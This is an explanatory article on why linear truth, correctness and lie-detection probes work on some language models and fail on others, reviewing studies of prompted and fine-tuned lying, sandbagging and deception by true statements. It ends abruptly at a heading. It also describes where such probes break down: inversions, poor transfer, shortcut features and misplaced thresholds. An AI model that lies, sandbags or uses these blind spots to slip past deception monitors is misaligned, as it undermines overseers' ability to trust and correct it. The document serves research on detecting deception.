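# Why linear truthfulness and correctness probes work on some language models and fail on others

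## Linear probes and what it means for one to work

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes numbers from inside a neural network and predicts a property of what the network is processing. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the technique to Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, who introduced it on image-recognition networks. On language models, researchers mostly use probes to predict whether a statement is true, whether the model's own answer is right, how unsure the model is, or whether it is lying.

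Language models write false sentences as fluently as true ones, so readers often can't tell them apart from the text alone. There is some reason to expect that a model's internal activations differ between the two. A model learns by predicting what comes next in a text, and Azaria and Mitchell (2023) pointed out in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* that what comes next depends on whether the last sentence was true. For example, a correction is more likely after "The sun orbits the Earth". In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) studied a related tendency, that true statements appear near other true statements. They built a one-layer toy model in which this tendency was enough to separate true from false statements internally.

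Probes detect this much better in some models than in others. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested lie detectors on 31 models with public weights and found that the detectors' scores on prompted lies rose with model capability.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are mostly words, parts of words and punctuation marks. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) uses the example "Mike Trout plays for the", which is five tokens. The model turns each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector at each token using only that token and the ones before it. The model then uses the last token's vector in the last layer to compute a probability for every possible next token. In this example, "Angels" should get a high probability.

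An activation is the vector that a model produces at one layer for one token. Probe builders normally take it from the residual stream, the running sum that every layer adds to. Llama-3.1-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Meta, has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, so a sentence of eight tokens produces 256 activations. A probe usually uses just one of these, most commonly from the last token of the statement, because only that token's activation can reflect the whole sentence. In "The earth is round", the activation at "The" can't reflect the words that come after it.

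### The score and two ways to fit it

Write h for an activation. A linear probe computes the score

s = w·h + b

where w is a list of weights as long as h, and b is a constant. The product w·h means: multiply each entry of h by its weight and add up the results. With h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (1, 0.5, −2) and b = 0.3, the score is 2 − 0.5 − 1 + 0.3 = 0.8. A threshold turns the score into a verdict, for instance "true" above zero and "false" below. The weights also define a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far along that direction an activation lies.

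The simplest way to find w is to run the model on labelled statements, average the activations of the true ones, average those of the false ones, and subtract:

w = μ₊ − μ₋

Setting the threshold halfway between the two averages then determines b. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) calls this method mass-mean probing; other papers call it difference of means or mean shift.

Logistic regression feeds the score through the function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and treats the result as the probability that the statement is true. A score of 0.8 becomes a probability of 0.69. An optimiser adjusts w and b to make the training labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. Alpman and Altun (2026) note in *Train Once, Transfer Where?* that on balanced and centred data, a stronger penalty brings the direction of w closer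 to the difference of means.

Logistic regression and the difference of means can give quite different directions, and Marks and Tegmark explain why. Suppose activations have only two entries. Truth moves the first entry by t, which is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. An unrelated feature, such as the formality of the sentence, moves both entries by f. The activation is then (t + f, f). Averaging cancels f, so the difference of means lies along (1, 0), the direction in which truth moves the activation, but the resulting score t + f is noisy. Logistic regression approaches (1, −1), whose score is exactly t, so it separates true from false statements better on data like these. On text where the second entry varies for some other reason, subtracting that entry can add noise instead of removing it.

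Marks and Tegmark also tested how directions found by different probes affect the model's output. They learned directions from statements about cities and added them to the activations of LLaMA-2-13B while the model labelled statements about Spanish words as true or false. Adding the difference-of-means direction moved the labelling of false statements 77% of the way to that of true ones, while adding the logistic regression direction moved it only 13%. On the 70-billion-parameter version, the effects were similar, at 58% and 55%. So a probe can classify well along a direction that has little effect on what the model does, and how often this happens may depend on the model.

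A linear probe with thousands of weights, trained on a few hundred statements, can usually separate them perfectly even if their labels are random. Training accuracy is therefore almost meaningless, and only scores on examples not used in training are useful.

### Truth, correctness, uncertainty and lying

A truth probe predicts whether a statement the model processes is true. A correctness probe predicts whether the model's own answer is right or, if the probe runs before the answer begins, whether it will be right. An uncertainty probe predicts how unsure the model is, for example how much its answers would vary if it were asked the same question many times. A lie probe predicts whether the model is asserting something it believes to be false. In practice, "believes" refers to how the model answers when nothing pushes it to deceive.

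Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra.

| What happens | Statement true? | Answer correct? | Model unsure? | Model lying? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident honest mistake: "Sydney" on every try | No | No | No | No |
| Lie on instruction: "Sydney", though the model reliably gives "Canberra" when asked plainly | No | No | No | Yes |
| Lucky guess: "Canberra", but other tries give Sydney or Melbourne | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

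When a model confidently states a falsehood it has learned as true, neither a lie probe nor an uncertainty probe should flag the statement. A truth probe that accurately reflects the model's internal state would probably classify it as true. However good the probes are, a lie probe will miss factual errors of this kind, and an uncertainty probe will miss deceit when the model is confident of the truth.

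Truth and correctness have the same answers in the table, but their data come from different sources. Marks and Tegmark restrict truth to declarative statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", and set aside whether a reply to a question is correct. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) instead trains its probes on free-form answers that the model wrote itself. Correctness and confidence can also be separate inside the model. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports Miao and Ungar's finding that the direction of a linear accuracy probe was nearly at right angles to the direction for the confidence a model states in words.

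Lying is the hardest of the four to label. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer on a statement it otherwise gets right. Some lie probes learn from a simpler label: whether the prompt told the model to deceive. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives a formula for how often this label matches real lying when honest and deceptive instructions are equally common: ½[(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive], where each d is the rate of lying under that instruction. If a model lies 5% of the time under the honest instruction and 60% under the deceptive one, the match rate is ½(0.95 + 0.60), or about 0.78, so more than a fifth of the labels would be wrong.

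Role-play makes the target even less clear, because a model playing a conspiracy theorist says false things that its character believes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing probes on such answers and found that many failed. A model can also deceive without lying. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) showed that some models reliably mislead with statements that are not false. Papers often call a lie probe a deception probe, although deception is broader than what the probe measures.

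### Ranking and thresholds

Most papers report a probe's performance as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose three true statements score 3, 2 and 1, and three false ones score 2.5, 0 and −1. That makes nine pairs of one true and one false statement. The 3 is higher than all three false scores, and the 2 and the 1 are each higher than two of them. The true statement therefore scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, so AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78.

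A perfect ranking gives an AUROC of 1, and random scores give about 0.5. Values well below 0.5 are a different kind of failure, called an inversion, in which the scores are informative but point the wrong way. Flipping the sign of every score in the example lowers AUROC to 2/9, or 0.22, without removing any information. Anyone with a few labelled examples from the new data can detect an inversion and undo it.

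Balanced accuracy is the mean of a probe's accuracy on true statements and its accuracy on false ones, measured at a fixed threshold. With the threshold at 0.5, the probe in the example gets all three true statements and two of the three false ones right, so its balanced accuracy is (1 + 0.67)/2, or 0.83. Averaging over the two classes prevents a probe from scoring well just by favoring the more common one. If 90 of 100 statements are true, a probe that always returns "true" is 90% accurate, but its balanced accuracy is 0.5.

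Suppose a new style of text adds 4 to every score. The true statements now score 7, 6 and 5, and the false ones 6.5, 4 and 3. The order has not changed, so AUROC is still 0.78. But every score is above the old threshold of 0.5, so the probe labels every statement true and balanced accuracy drops to 0.5. Moving the threshold to 4.5 restores the earlier 0.83. A reader who sees only AUROC would not notice that the old threshold fails, and one who sees only accuracy might conclude that the probe cannot distinguish true statements from false ones.

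### Same data, new data, and a threshold in use

When a paper reports that a probe works, this may mean that the probe separates the two classes on held-out examples of the kind it was trained on, that it separates them on a new kind of example, or that it classifies examples acceptably well at a threshold fixed in advance. Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others.

Probes succeed most easily on the same kind of data they were trained on, but this success is also the easiest to misread. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) argues that a raw probe score can't be interpreted without knowing how well a classifier could predict the labels from the text alone, without any activations. Garg trained such classifiers on short runs of letters and words from Marks and Tegmark's true-false datasets. They stayed near chance on most of the datasets, but reached 0.97 to 0.99 accuracy on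 the two that compare numbers ("x is larger than y"), because the answer can be predicted from the wording of the numbers. A probe score of 0.99 on those two datasets therefore shows almost nothing about the model.

Transfer is a probe's performance on a kind of data it was not trained on, and it can fail completely. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that probes trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on HaluEval, a benchmark of hallucinated answers. These scores are below chance, and testing only on TruthfulQA would not have revealed the problem. Probes retrained on HaluEval reached 0.99, so the information was present, but in a direction almost at right angles to the one the TruthfulQA probe had found.

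A probe can rank statements fairly well and still classify them poorly at a fixed threshold. Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier on ready-made statements, then applied it to 245 sentences written by the model OPT-6.7b. Using the 28th layer, it ranked the sentences with an AUROC of 0.76, but its accuracy at the default threshold of 0.5 was only 64%. It classified about 70% of the sentences as true, when roughly half were. Azaria and Mitchell then used 30% of the labelled sentences to choose a new threshold, which averaged 0.88, and accuracy on the rest rose to 71%. For probes that flag unsafe prompts, Alpman and Altun likewise advise setting the threshold on ordinary harmless traffic from the setting where the probe will be used.

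### Refitting a probe and carrying one across

The claim that probes work across models can also mean two things. Usually it means that researchers run each model on the same statements, collect its activations and fit new probe weights. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* does this for four models. Much less often, it means that researchers fit the probe weights on one model and apply them to another.

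A probe's weights do not carry over directly from one model to another. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) points out that models differ in how many layers they have and how long their activations are, and that even when the lengths match, the coordinates need not correspond. The paper instead describes each example by its angles to a shared set of anchor examples (300 for quiz questions) and fits the probe on those angles. The probe's task was to predict the correct option before the model answered. On MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, AUROC was 0.962 on the model the probe was trained on and 0.959 on a different model. On TruthfulQA, it fell from 0.89 to 0.73.

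Alpman and Altun instead rotate one model's activation space onto another's, using 600 unlabelled sentences to find the rotation. Across 12 pairings among four models, a difference-of-means probe for TruthfulQA scored 0.87 on the model it was fitted to and 0.82 on the other model. They still recommend fitting a new probe whenever labelled texts are available, since that takes little work.

A probe can transfer between closely related models, such as a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and a chat model made by training it further. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) applied a probe from the base version of Mistral-7B unchanged to the instruction-tuned version. On statements about cities, it scored 95.8%, against 95.9% for a probe fitted on the tuned model.

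### The early dispute

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, set out to find a truth direction with no labels at all. They turned each yes-no question into two texts, one answered "Yes" and one "No", and subtracted from each group its own average activation so that the bare difference between the two words dropped out. Then they searched for a linear probe whose two probabilities, p₊ and p₋, behave like those of a statement and its negation. The loss for one question is

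(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term makes the probabilities add up to 1. The second keeps the probe from giving 0.5 for everything. Over ten datasets and five models, the probe reached 71.2% accuracy. The models' own answers reached 67.2% after a correction for bias towards one option, and logistic regression with labels reached 83.7%. A misleading prefix full of wrongly answered questions cut the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy stayed above 82%.

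Azaria and Mitchell did use labels. They wrote 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, trained a classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth. The classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, so it was not a linear probe, although later papers treat it as a founding case. At the best layer, it averaged 71% accuracy on OPT-6.7b and 83% on LLaMA2-7b. Few-shot prompting OPT-6.7b to label the statements did little better than chance. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) reproduced the pattern on both models.

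Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the method on LLaMA 30b and at first got similar results. They then tested the probes on negated sentences. Probes trained on affirmative statements scored 81% to 83% on scientific facts but only 37% to 41% on negated facts such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Across two topics and three layers, five of six probes did worse than chance on negations. Adding negated statements from the other topic to the training data, along with the affirmative versions of the test statements, raised accuracy to between 53% and 63%. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned something that accompanies truth in the training sentences. For example, a probe might rely on an association between "earth" and "sun", which stays the same when "not" reverses the sentence's truth value.

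Marks and Tegmark designed their study around this objection. They used short, uncontroversial statements, included negated versions, and judged probes by how well they transferred between dissimilar datasets. On the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, probes trained only on number comparisons classified Spanish-English translations with more than 95% accuracy. Garg's recheck supports this part of their case, because a text-only classifier with the same training scored 0.49 on the translations. Wording can explain success within the number datasets but cannot explain the transfer. Marks and Tegmark concede that, with statements this simple, they cannot distinguish truth from related properties such as being commonly believed or verifiable.

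A probe might also create the direction itself, because it has many weights to fit. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, tested this by replacing the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random ones. They took activations from layer 12 for statements about animals, fitted four kinds of classifier on 70% of them and tested on the rest. AUROC was 0.50 for logistic regression, 0.58 for the difference of means, 0.52 for a small neural network and 0.50 for a support vector machine, another linear method. With the pretrained weights, all four reached 1.0.

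The random-weights control shows that these probes can't produce a truth direction from an untrained model. It does not answer Levinstein and Herrmann's objection, because random weights remove what pretraining teaches a model about which words go together, as well as any knowledge of what is true. Bao and colleagues offer a separate explanation for the negation failures. They attribute the inconsistency to the language model and say that simple probes generalize to negated statements once the model is capable enough.

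## How much results differ between models

Bao and colleagues propose that a probe's success depends on how capable the model is. If so, the same probing method should give different results on different models. Measuring this requires running one method on many models with comparable data, labels and scoring. The largest such comparison tests lie probes, and smaller ones test truth probes and correctness probes.

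### Lie probes on 31 models

Until 2026, most evidence on lie probes came from Meta's chat model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct or weaker models. One group had found that these probes did poorly on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, but testing one model isn't enough to tell whether its capability or something else about it was responsible. Cooney therefore ran the same detectors on 31 models with two billion to about a trillion parameters.

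The test set, Varied Deception, consists of trivia questions. Each question appears twice, once after a system prompt (standing instructions at the start of a conversation) that encourages honesty and once after one that encourages lying. There are 64 honesty prompts and 64 lying prompts. The lying prompts include direct instructions, role-play and pressure, and half of them also tell the model to stick to its lie if challenged. The test set produces about 5,000 replies.

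A weak model told to lie might give a wrong answer because it doesn't know the right one. To avoid this, Cooney kept only the questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. This makes the comparison fairer, but each model then has its own set of questions, and a model that knows less probably faces easier ones. Some labels may still be wrong, especially for the role-play prompts.

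Two of the detectors in the study read activations. The "Apollo" probe comes from Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, and takes its name from Apollo Research, the organisation behind that work. Cooney's version works as follows:

1. Take short factual statements from Azaria and Mitchell's dataset and cut the last five words off each one.
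2. Put each shortened statement after a system prompt that asks for either honesty or deception.
3. Collect activations at one layer for the last five tokens, and train a classifier to tell the two kinds of prompt apart.
4. To test a new reply, score every token in it, leaving out any reasoning the model wrote beforehand, and average the scores.

Most of the shortened statements are not yet true or false, so the classifier has to rely mainly on how the instruction changes the activations.

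The "Did-You-Lie" probe reads a single token instead. After the model's reply, the user asks whether it lied in its last message, and the probe reads the activation at the model's "yes" or "no". In the training conversations, the model says which country a famous city is in. The system prompt tells it to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny having lied. Both an honest model and one that denies its lie answer "no", so the probe can't succeed by reading the answer word alone.

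Cooney fitted new probes for each model, searching each time for the best layer, settings and type of classifier. The classifier could be difference of means, logistic regression or a two-layer neural network, so some of the probes may not be linear. The search used another 3,000 Varied Deception replies, with different questions and prompts. Each score is therefore closer to the best this method can do on a model than to what an untuned probe would achieve.

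### Capability helps, with large exceptions

Detectors tended to do better on more capable models. Cooney measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks into one number. The Spearman correlation between this index and balanced accuracy ranged from 0.41 to 0.71 across four detectors. A Spearman correlation is 1 if the models come in the same order on both measures and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

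The activation probes are in the middle of this range, with rank correlations of about 0.52 for Apollo and 0.54 for Did-You-Lie, calculated from the paper's per-model scores. The 0.71 is for a language model judge that reads the tested model's written reasoning and answer but uses no activations. Part of the judge's trend is probably because older models such as Llama-3.3-70B write no separate reasoning for it to read. Its balanced accuracy on Llama-3.3-70B was only 0.53.

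The averages show a clear improvement too. On the 11 models with an index above 40, Apollo's balanced accuracy averaged 0.88 and never fell below 0.83. On the ten models with an index below 20, it averaged 0.79 and fell as low as 0.64. But individual models often depart from the trend:

| Model | Capability index | Apollo | Did-You-Lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 10 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-4B | 14 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
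| Llama-3.3-70B | 14 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-14B | 16 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-32B | 16 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 27 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 39 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 42 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 46 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54 | 0.84 | 0.73 |

Model size explains little of the difference in results. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B come from the same developer and generation and have the same index, yet Apollo did much worse on the larger one. It did far better on Qwen3.5-4B than on Qwen3-32B, which has eight times as many parameters. It did no better on Kimi K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters and the highest index in the study, than on Llama-3.3-70B.

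Apollo's scores are 0.81 on Gemma 3 27B and 0.95 on Qwen3.5-27B, which is the same size. The two models differ in developer, release date and capability, so this comparison can't show which of these matters.

The results also depend on the probe, since the correlation between the two probes' rankings of the models is only about 0.6. The probes disagree most clearly on the Gemma 4 family. From the smallest of its four models to the largest, Apollo's balanced accuracy rises from 0.79 to 0.83, 0.91 and 0.95, while Did-You-Lie's rises from 0.76 to 0.82, then falls to 0.77 and 0.68. Apollo's success on the largest model, Gemma 4 31B, shows that the model's activations differ between lying and honest replies, so missing information can't explain Did-You-Lie's low score there.

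A small change to a probe's training data can change which model looks easier to probe. Cooney trained a second version of the Apollo probe on a more varied set of honest and deceptive instructions. Median balanced accuracy over all models fell only slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81. But the older Qwen3.5-27B went from scoring 0.11 higher than Qwen3.6-27B with the original data (0.95 against 0.84) to scoring 0.10 lower with the varied data (0.82 against 0.92).

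The effect of the follow-up question's wording also differs between models. When Cooney asked DeepSeek-V3.2 whether it had been honest instead of whether it had lied, balanced accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.73. On Qwen3.5-4B, asking whether the answer was truthful raised balanced accuracy from 0.82 to 0.88.

Some of the spread in balanced accuracy may come from how the thresholds were set. For each model, Cooney chose a threshold at which the probe flagged 1% of replies to ordinary requests from Alpaca, a public dataset of instructions. The probe may flag a different share of honest trivia answers, and that share may vary between models. If it were also 1%, a balanced accuracy of 0.95 would mean that the probe caught 91% of lies, and 0.74 would mean that it caught 49%.

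Thresholds are also easy to get wrong. The Apollo probe averages its scores over a whole reply, but the code that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues released set the threshold from single-token scores. When Cooney set it from whole-reply averages instead, the share of lies caught on a role-playing dataset fell from 96% to 73%.

All these results concern prompted lying, and both probes did much worse on models fine-tuned to lie.

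Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) used a more uniform design in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, probing the middle layer of each Llama 3 model they tested, from 1 to 405 billion parameters. They fitted logistic regression on the last token of the reply's content and used the probe during further training to choose which replies an expensive, reliable reviewer should check. With a threshold that caught 99% of lies, the rate of undetected deception after training was 34% for the smallest model and 14% for the largest. This supports a benefit from size within one family, but the rate also depends on how each model responded to the training, not only on the probe.

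### Negated statements on eight Llama models

Bao and colleagues found evidence in eight Llama models that how well truth probes work depends on the model's capability. They trained probes on affirmative statements about one topic, such as animals or cities, and tested them on negations of the same statements, which changed the wording and labels but not the underlying facts. They repeated this for six topics and four kinds of classifier, and counted a topic as a success if AUROC was above 0.5.

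| Models | Topics on which the probes succeeded |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, chat | 6 of 6 |

The newer generation's 8-billion-parameter model matches the older generation's 13-billion-parameter model, so size alone doesn't explain these results either. Bao and colleagues found that the four classifiers gave almost the same results from Llama-2-13B-Chat onward, and they think this suggests that the model matters more than the choice of classifier.

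The criterion for success is very weak, though, because a probe with random scores would get an AUROC above 0.5 about half the time. If the six topics were independent, such a probe would have about a 34% chance (22/64) of succeeding on at least four of them. The middle rows of the table are therefore hard to distinguish from chance by the number of successes alone.

A random probe would have a 1 in 64 chance of succeeding on all six topics and the same chance of failing on all six. The probe on Llama-2-7B failed on all six, so its result is probably not random either. Such consistent failure suggests an inversion like the one Levinstein and Herrmann found on LLaMA 30b.

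The choice of layer may also explain the difference. Bao and colleagues used one layer per model, where the true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. In Llama-3.1-8B, this was clearly layer 12. In Llama-2-7B, only the translation statements had a clear peak in this separation, so the choice was less certain.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) shows how much the choice of layer can matter. Probes trained on simple affirmative facts were nearly perfect on such facts from layer 4 onward. On negated facts, their AUROC was close to 0 between layers 4 and 10, but they generalized well in the middle layers. If a similar change happens later in Llama-2-7B, a probe at layer 12 could fail even though one at a later layer would succeed. Bao and colleagues' result shows that the same procedure gives different results on different models,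 but it doesn't show that weaker models have no consistent truth direction at any layer.

### Three model families in one contest

Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* was a lie-detection contest held in July 2026. The organisers established what a model believed by repeatedly asking it about the same topic without any pressure to lie. The models came from the Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3 and Nemotron 3 Super families and had between 27 and 120 billion parameters. They included versions fine-tuned to lie in different styles.

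EleutherAI, a research organisation that took part, published the scores of the organisers' baseline detectors on two validation sets, Iris and Notus. These are the AUROC values for three probes and a text-only judge:

| Baseline | Iris: Nemotron | Iris: Qwen | Iris: Gemma | Notus: Nemotron | Notus: Qwen | Notus: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.475 | 0.950 | 0.812 | 0.548 | 0.617 | 0.464 |
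| Follow-up probe | 0.479 | 0.989 | 0.753 | 0.507 | 0.480 | 0.583 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.491 | 0.854 | 0.338 | 0.507 | 0.495 | 0.705 |
| Text-only judge | 0.970 | 0.964 | 0.949 | 0.611 | 0.526 | 0.530 |

On Iris, the mean probe was almost perfect on Qwen, fairly good on Gemma and useless on Nemotron. Bad labels can't explain its failure on Nemotron, because the judge reached 0.970 on the same replies. On Qwen, the mean probe's AUROC was 0.950 but its balanced accuracy was only 0.635, so its threshold was badly placed.

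The training data may explain part of the difference between model families. Of the 23 datasets that teams received to develop their detectors, 19 came from Qwen models, three from Gemma and one from Nemotron. The mean probe's scores on Iris follow the same order. If the baseline probes were trained on these datasets, the Qwen probe would have been trained on many more styles of lying than the others.

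This explanation is plausible but not established. Three families can come in six orders, so the match would occur by chance one time in six. More Qwen data also didn't help much on Notus, where none of the three probes scored above 0.62 on Qwen. The extra data may help only with lies similar to those in Iris. Training each family's probe on the same number and kinds of datasets would show whether the gap remains.

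The Did-You-Lie scores on Gemma show why it can be misleading to describe a model as easy or hard to probe. AUROC was 0.338 on Iris, an inversion, and 0.705 on Notus, the highest of any baseline there. Of the three model families, Gemma was the worst for this probe on Iris and the best on Notus.

### Better scores on familiar data, poor transfer

An August 2026 comparison of five small chat models (Llama versions with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and Gemma 2 versions with 2 and 9 billion) used the same text for every model, so that differences in what the models write would not affect the results. The text came from three sets of replies by Llama-3.3-70B: role-play, insider trading, and sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Because the small models only processed another model's lies, the results may not apply to lies they generate themselves.

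Each probe was a logistic regression on activations averaged over the reply, at the same relative depth in every model. On held-out role-play replies, AUROC rose with size in the Llama models, from 0.863 to 0.908 to 0.936. These figures come from five-fold cross-validation, which tests on each fifth of the data in turn. With a single training/test split, the 8-billion-parameter model's AUROC varied from 0.88 to 0.97 depending on the random split, because the test set had only about 17 honest dialogues. That range is wider than the gap between the smallest and largest Llama models.

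The improvement with size did not carry over to new data. In 30 tests of probes on a dataset other than the one they were trained on, the mean AUROC was 0.468. Probes trained on role-play ranked the sandbagging replies in the wrong order on all five models, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273. The lowest was on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, which had the best role-play score in its family. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) also reports that probe performance collapsed on shifted data for Gemma 3 models from 1 to 27 billion parameters.

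Format may be part of the reason, since the role-play replies are free dialogue and the sandbagging replies are answers to multiple-choice questions. Probes trained and tested on sandbagging scored between 0.99 and 1.00 on every model, even the smallest, which suggests they could use some shortcut in the text. A larger model might represent such a shortcut more clearly, which would raise the probe's score on familiar data without making it better at detecting deception.

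Correctness probes can also rank models differently on new data. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* tested three chat models with two to three billion parameters. The recipe adds the word "True" or "False" after the model's own answer and trains a probe to predict whether the added word is right. All the training used TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and one of the tests used PopQA, which asks about more obscure subjects. These are the AUROC values for two linear probes:

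| Probe and data | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, TriviaQA validation | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Difference of means, PopQA | not significant | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Logistic regression, TriviaQA validation | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Logistic regression, PopQA | not significant | 0.65 | 0.59 |

On the familiar data, difference of means and logistic regression both did best on Gemma. On PopQA, neither beat chance significantly on Gemma, and difference of means did best on Qwen while logistic regression did best on Llama. Labelling may contribute to these differences. The models often responded to PopQA questions by asking for clarification, which the automatic grading marked as wrong. If one model asks for clarification more often than another, a probe may partly be detecting those requests.

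### What a fair comparison needs

Models given the same prompts may not tell comparable lies. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) put open models in 12 kinds of situation that encourage lying. GPT-OSS-20B lied in 25.6% of cases, GPT-OSS-120B in 41.7% and Qwen3-235B in 20.1%. The kind of situation mattered even more. Every model lied in more than 76% of the sandbagging cases but in less than about 32% of those that tempted it to agree with a user. Researchers who collect whatever lies each model tells may therefore test the probe on a different mixture of lies for each model.

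Labelling errors can also produce differences between models. When Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 review their candidate lies, about a quarter of the labels changed. Suppose that 5% of the labels are wrong for one model and 15% for another, with the same error rate for lies and honest replies. A perfect detector would then have a balanced accuracy of 0.95 on the first model and 0.85 on the second. Many of the gaps between models in Cooney's table are no larger than this difference of 0.10.

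A fair comparison between models needs the same mixture of lies for every model, questions that each model can answer, equal amounts of training data, and labels checked by hand. It should also report AUROC alongside accuracy at a fixed threshold, and fit the probes on several splits of the data. Rankings can reverse when the recipe or the test changes, so concluding that one model is easier to probe than another requires at least two recipes and two tests.

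When a test combines replies from several models, a detector can score well by recognising which model wrote the text if most of the lies come from one model and most of the honest replies from another. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues found this problem in sandbagging detectors in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*. The detectors caught 89% of deceptive replies when the replies were pooled from different models, but only 2% when the deceptive and honest replies came from the same model.

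These detectors read embeddings, vectors that summarise a text, rather than the model's own activations. An activation probe trained on lies from a fine-tuned model and honest replies from the original could make the same mistake, learning to detect the effects of fine-tuning instead of lying. Lin and colleagues recommend evaluating detectors on deceptive and honest replies from the same model, and running them on honest replies from two different models. In the second test, their own detectors told the two models' replies apart with high accuracy, although all the replies were honest.

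## Choosing training statements and labels

Any probe can learn a feature that merely correlates with the label in its training data, as Lin and colleagues' detectors did. Models differ in which facts they have learned and in how strongly their activations represent such features, so the same data can produce a truth probe on one model and a probe for something else on another.

### Keeping only facts the model knows

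"The city of Krasnodar is in Russia" helps to train a truth probe only if the model has learned where Krasnodar is. If it hasn't, its activations can't reflect whether the sentence is true, and the probe can fit the label only by using something else, such as the wording. If the model has instead learned the wrong country, the label contradicts what it learned.

Weaker models have more of both problems. Suppose one model has learned 950 of 1,000 facts, another has learned 600, and both are right about half of the rest by chance. A probe that read each model's true/false judgments perfectly would match 97.5% of the labels on the first model and only 80% on the second, just as if the second had been tested with more labelling errors.

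Something like this may explain a result from Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (*LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, 2025). On Azaria and Mitchell's simple true-false statements, AUROC was 0.59 for the Llama model with one billion parameters, 0.94 for the three-billion model and 0.98 for the 70-billion model. They also found that probes on Llama 3.1 8B did better on exam questions the model answered correctly than on the full set.

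The usual remedy is to filter the facts separately for each model:

1. Turn each fact into a question and ask it under an ordinary assistant prompt, with nothing that encourages lying.
2. Sample several answers with some randomness, so that uncertainty shows up as disagreement.
3. Keep the fact only if the answers agree with each other and with the truth.
4. To compare several models, keep only the facts that pass on all of them.

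von Klinski and colleagues sample five answers per question. A model that guesses at random on a yes-no question gives the right answer once with probability 1/2, but five times in a row with probability 1/32. Of 400 guessed questions, about 200 would pass a single check and only 12 or 13 would pass five. Repetition doesn't catch a model that answers "yes" whenever it is unsure, because it will be right five times out of five on every question whose answer is yes. Asking the opposite question as well would catch this.

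Checking what a model believes must not change the belief. Cooney considers it fairly safe to start the model's reply with neutral words such as "The answer is", but warns that an opening containing part of the answer may change the belief. Researchers should also have good evidence that the model still holds the belief when it lies, which is harder to get for models trained to lie.

The truth and the model's belief are the same on every fact that passes the filter, so the training data can't determine which of them the probe follows. To find out, researchers have to test the probe on facts that the model consistently gets wrong.

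### Answers given in character

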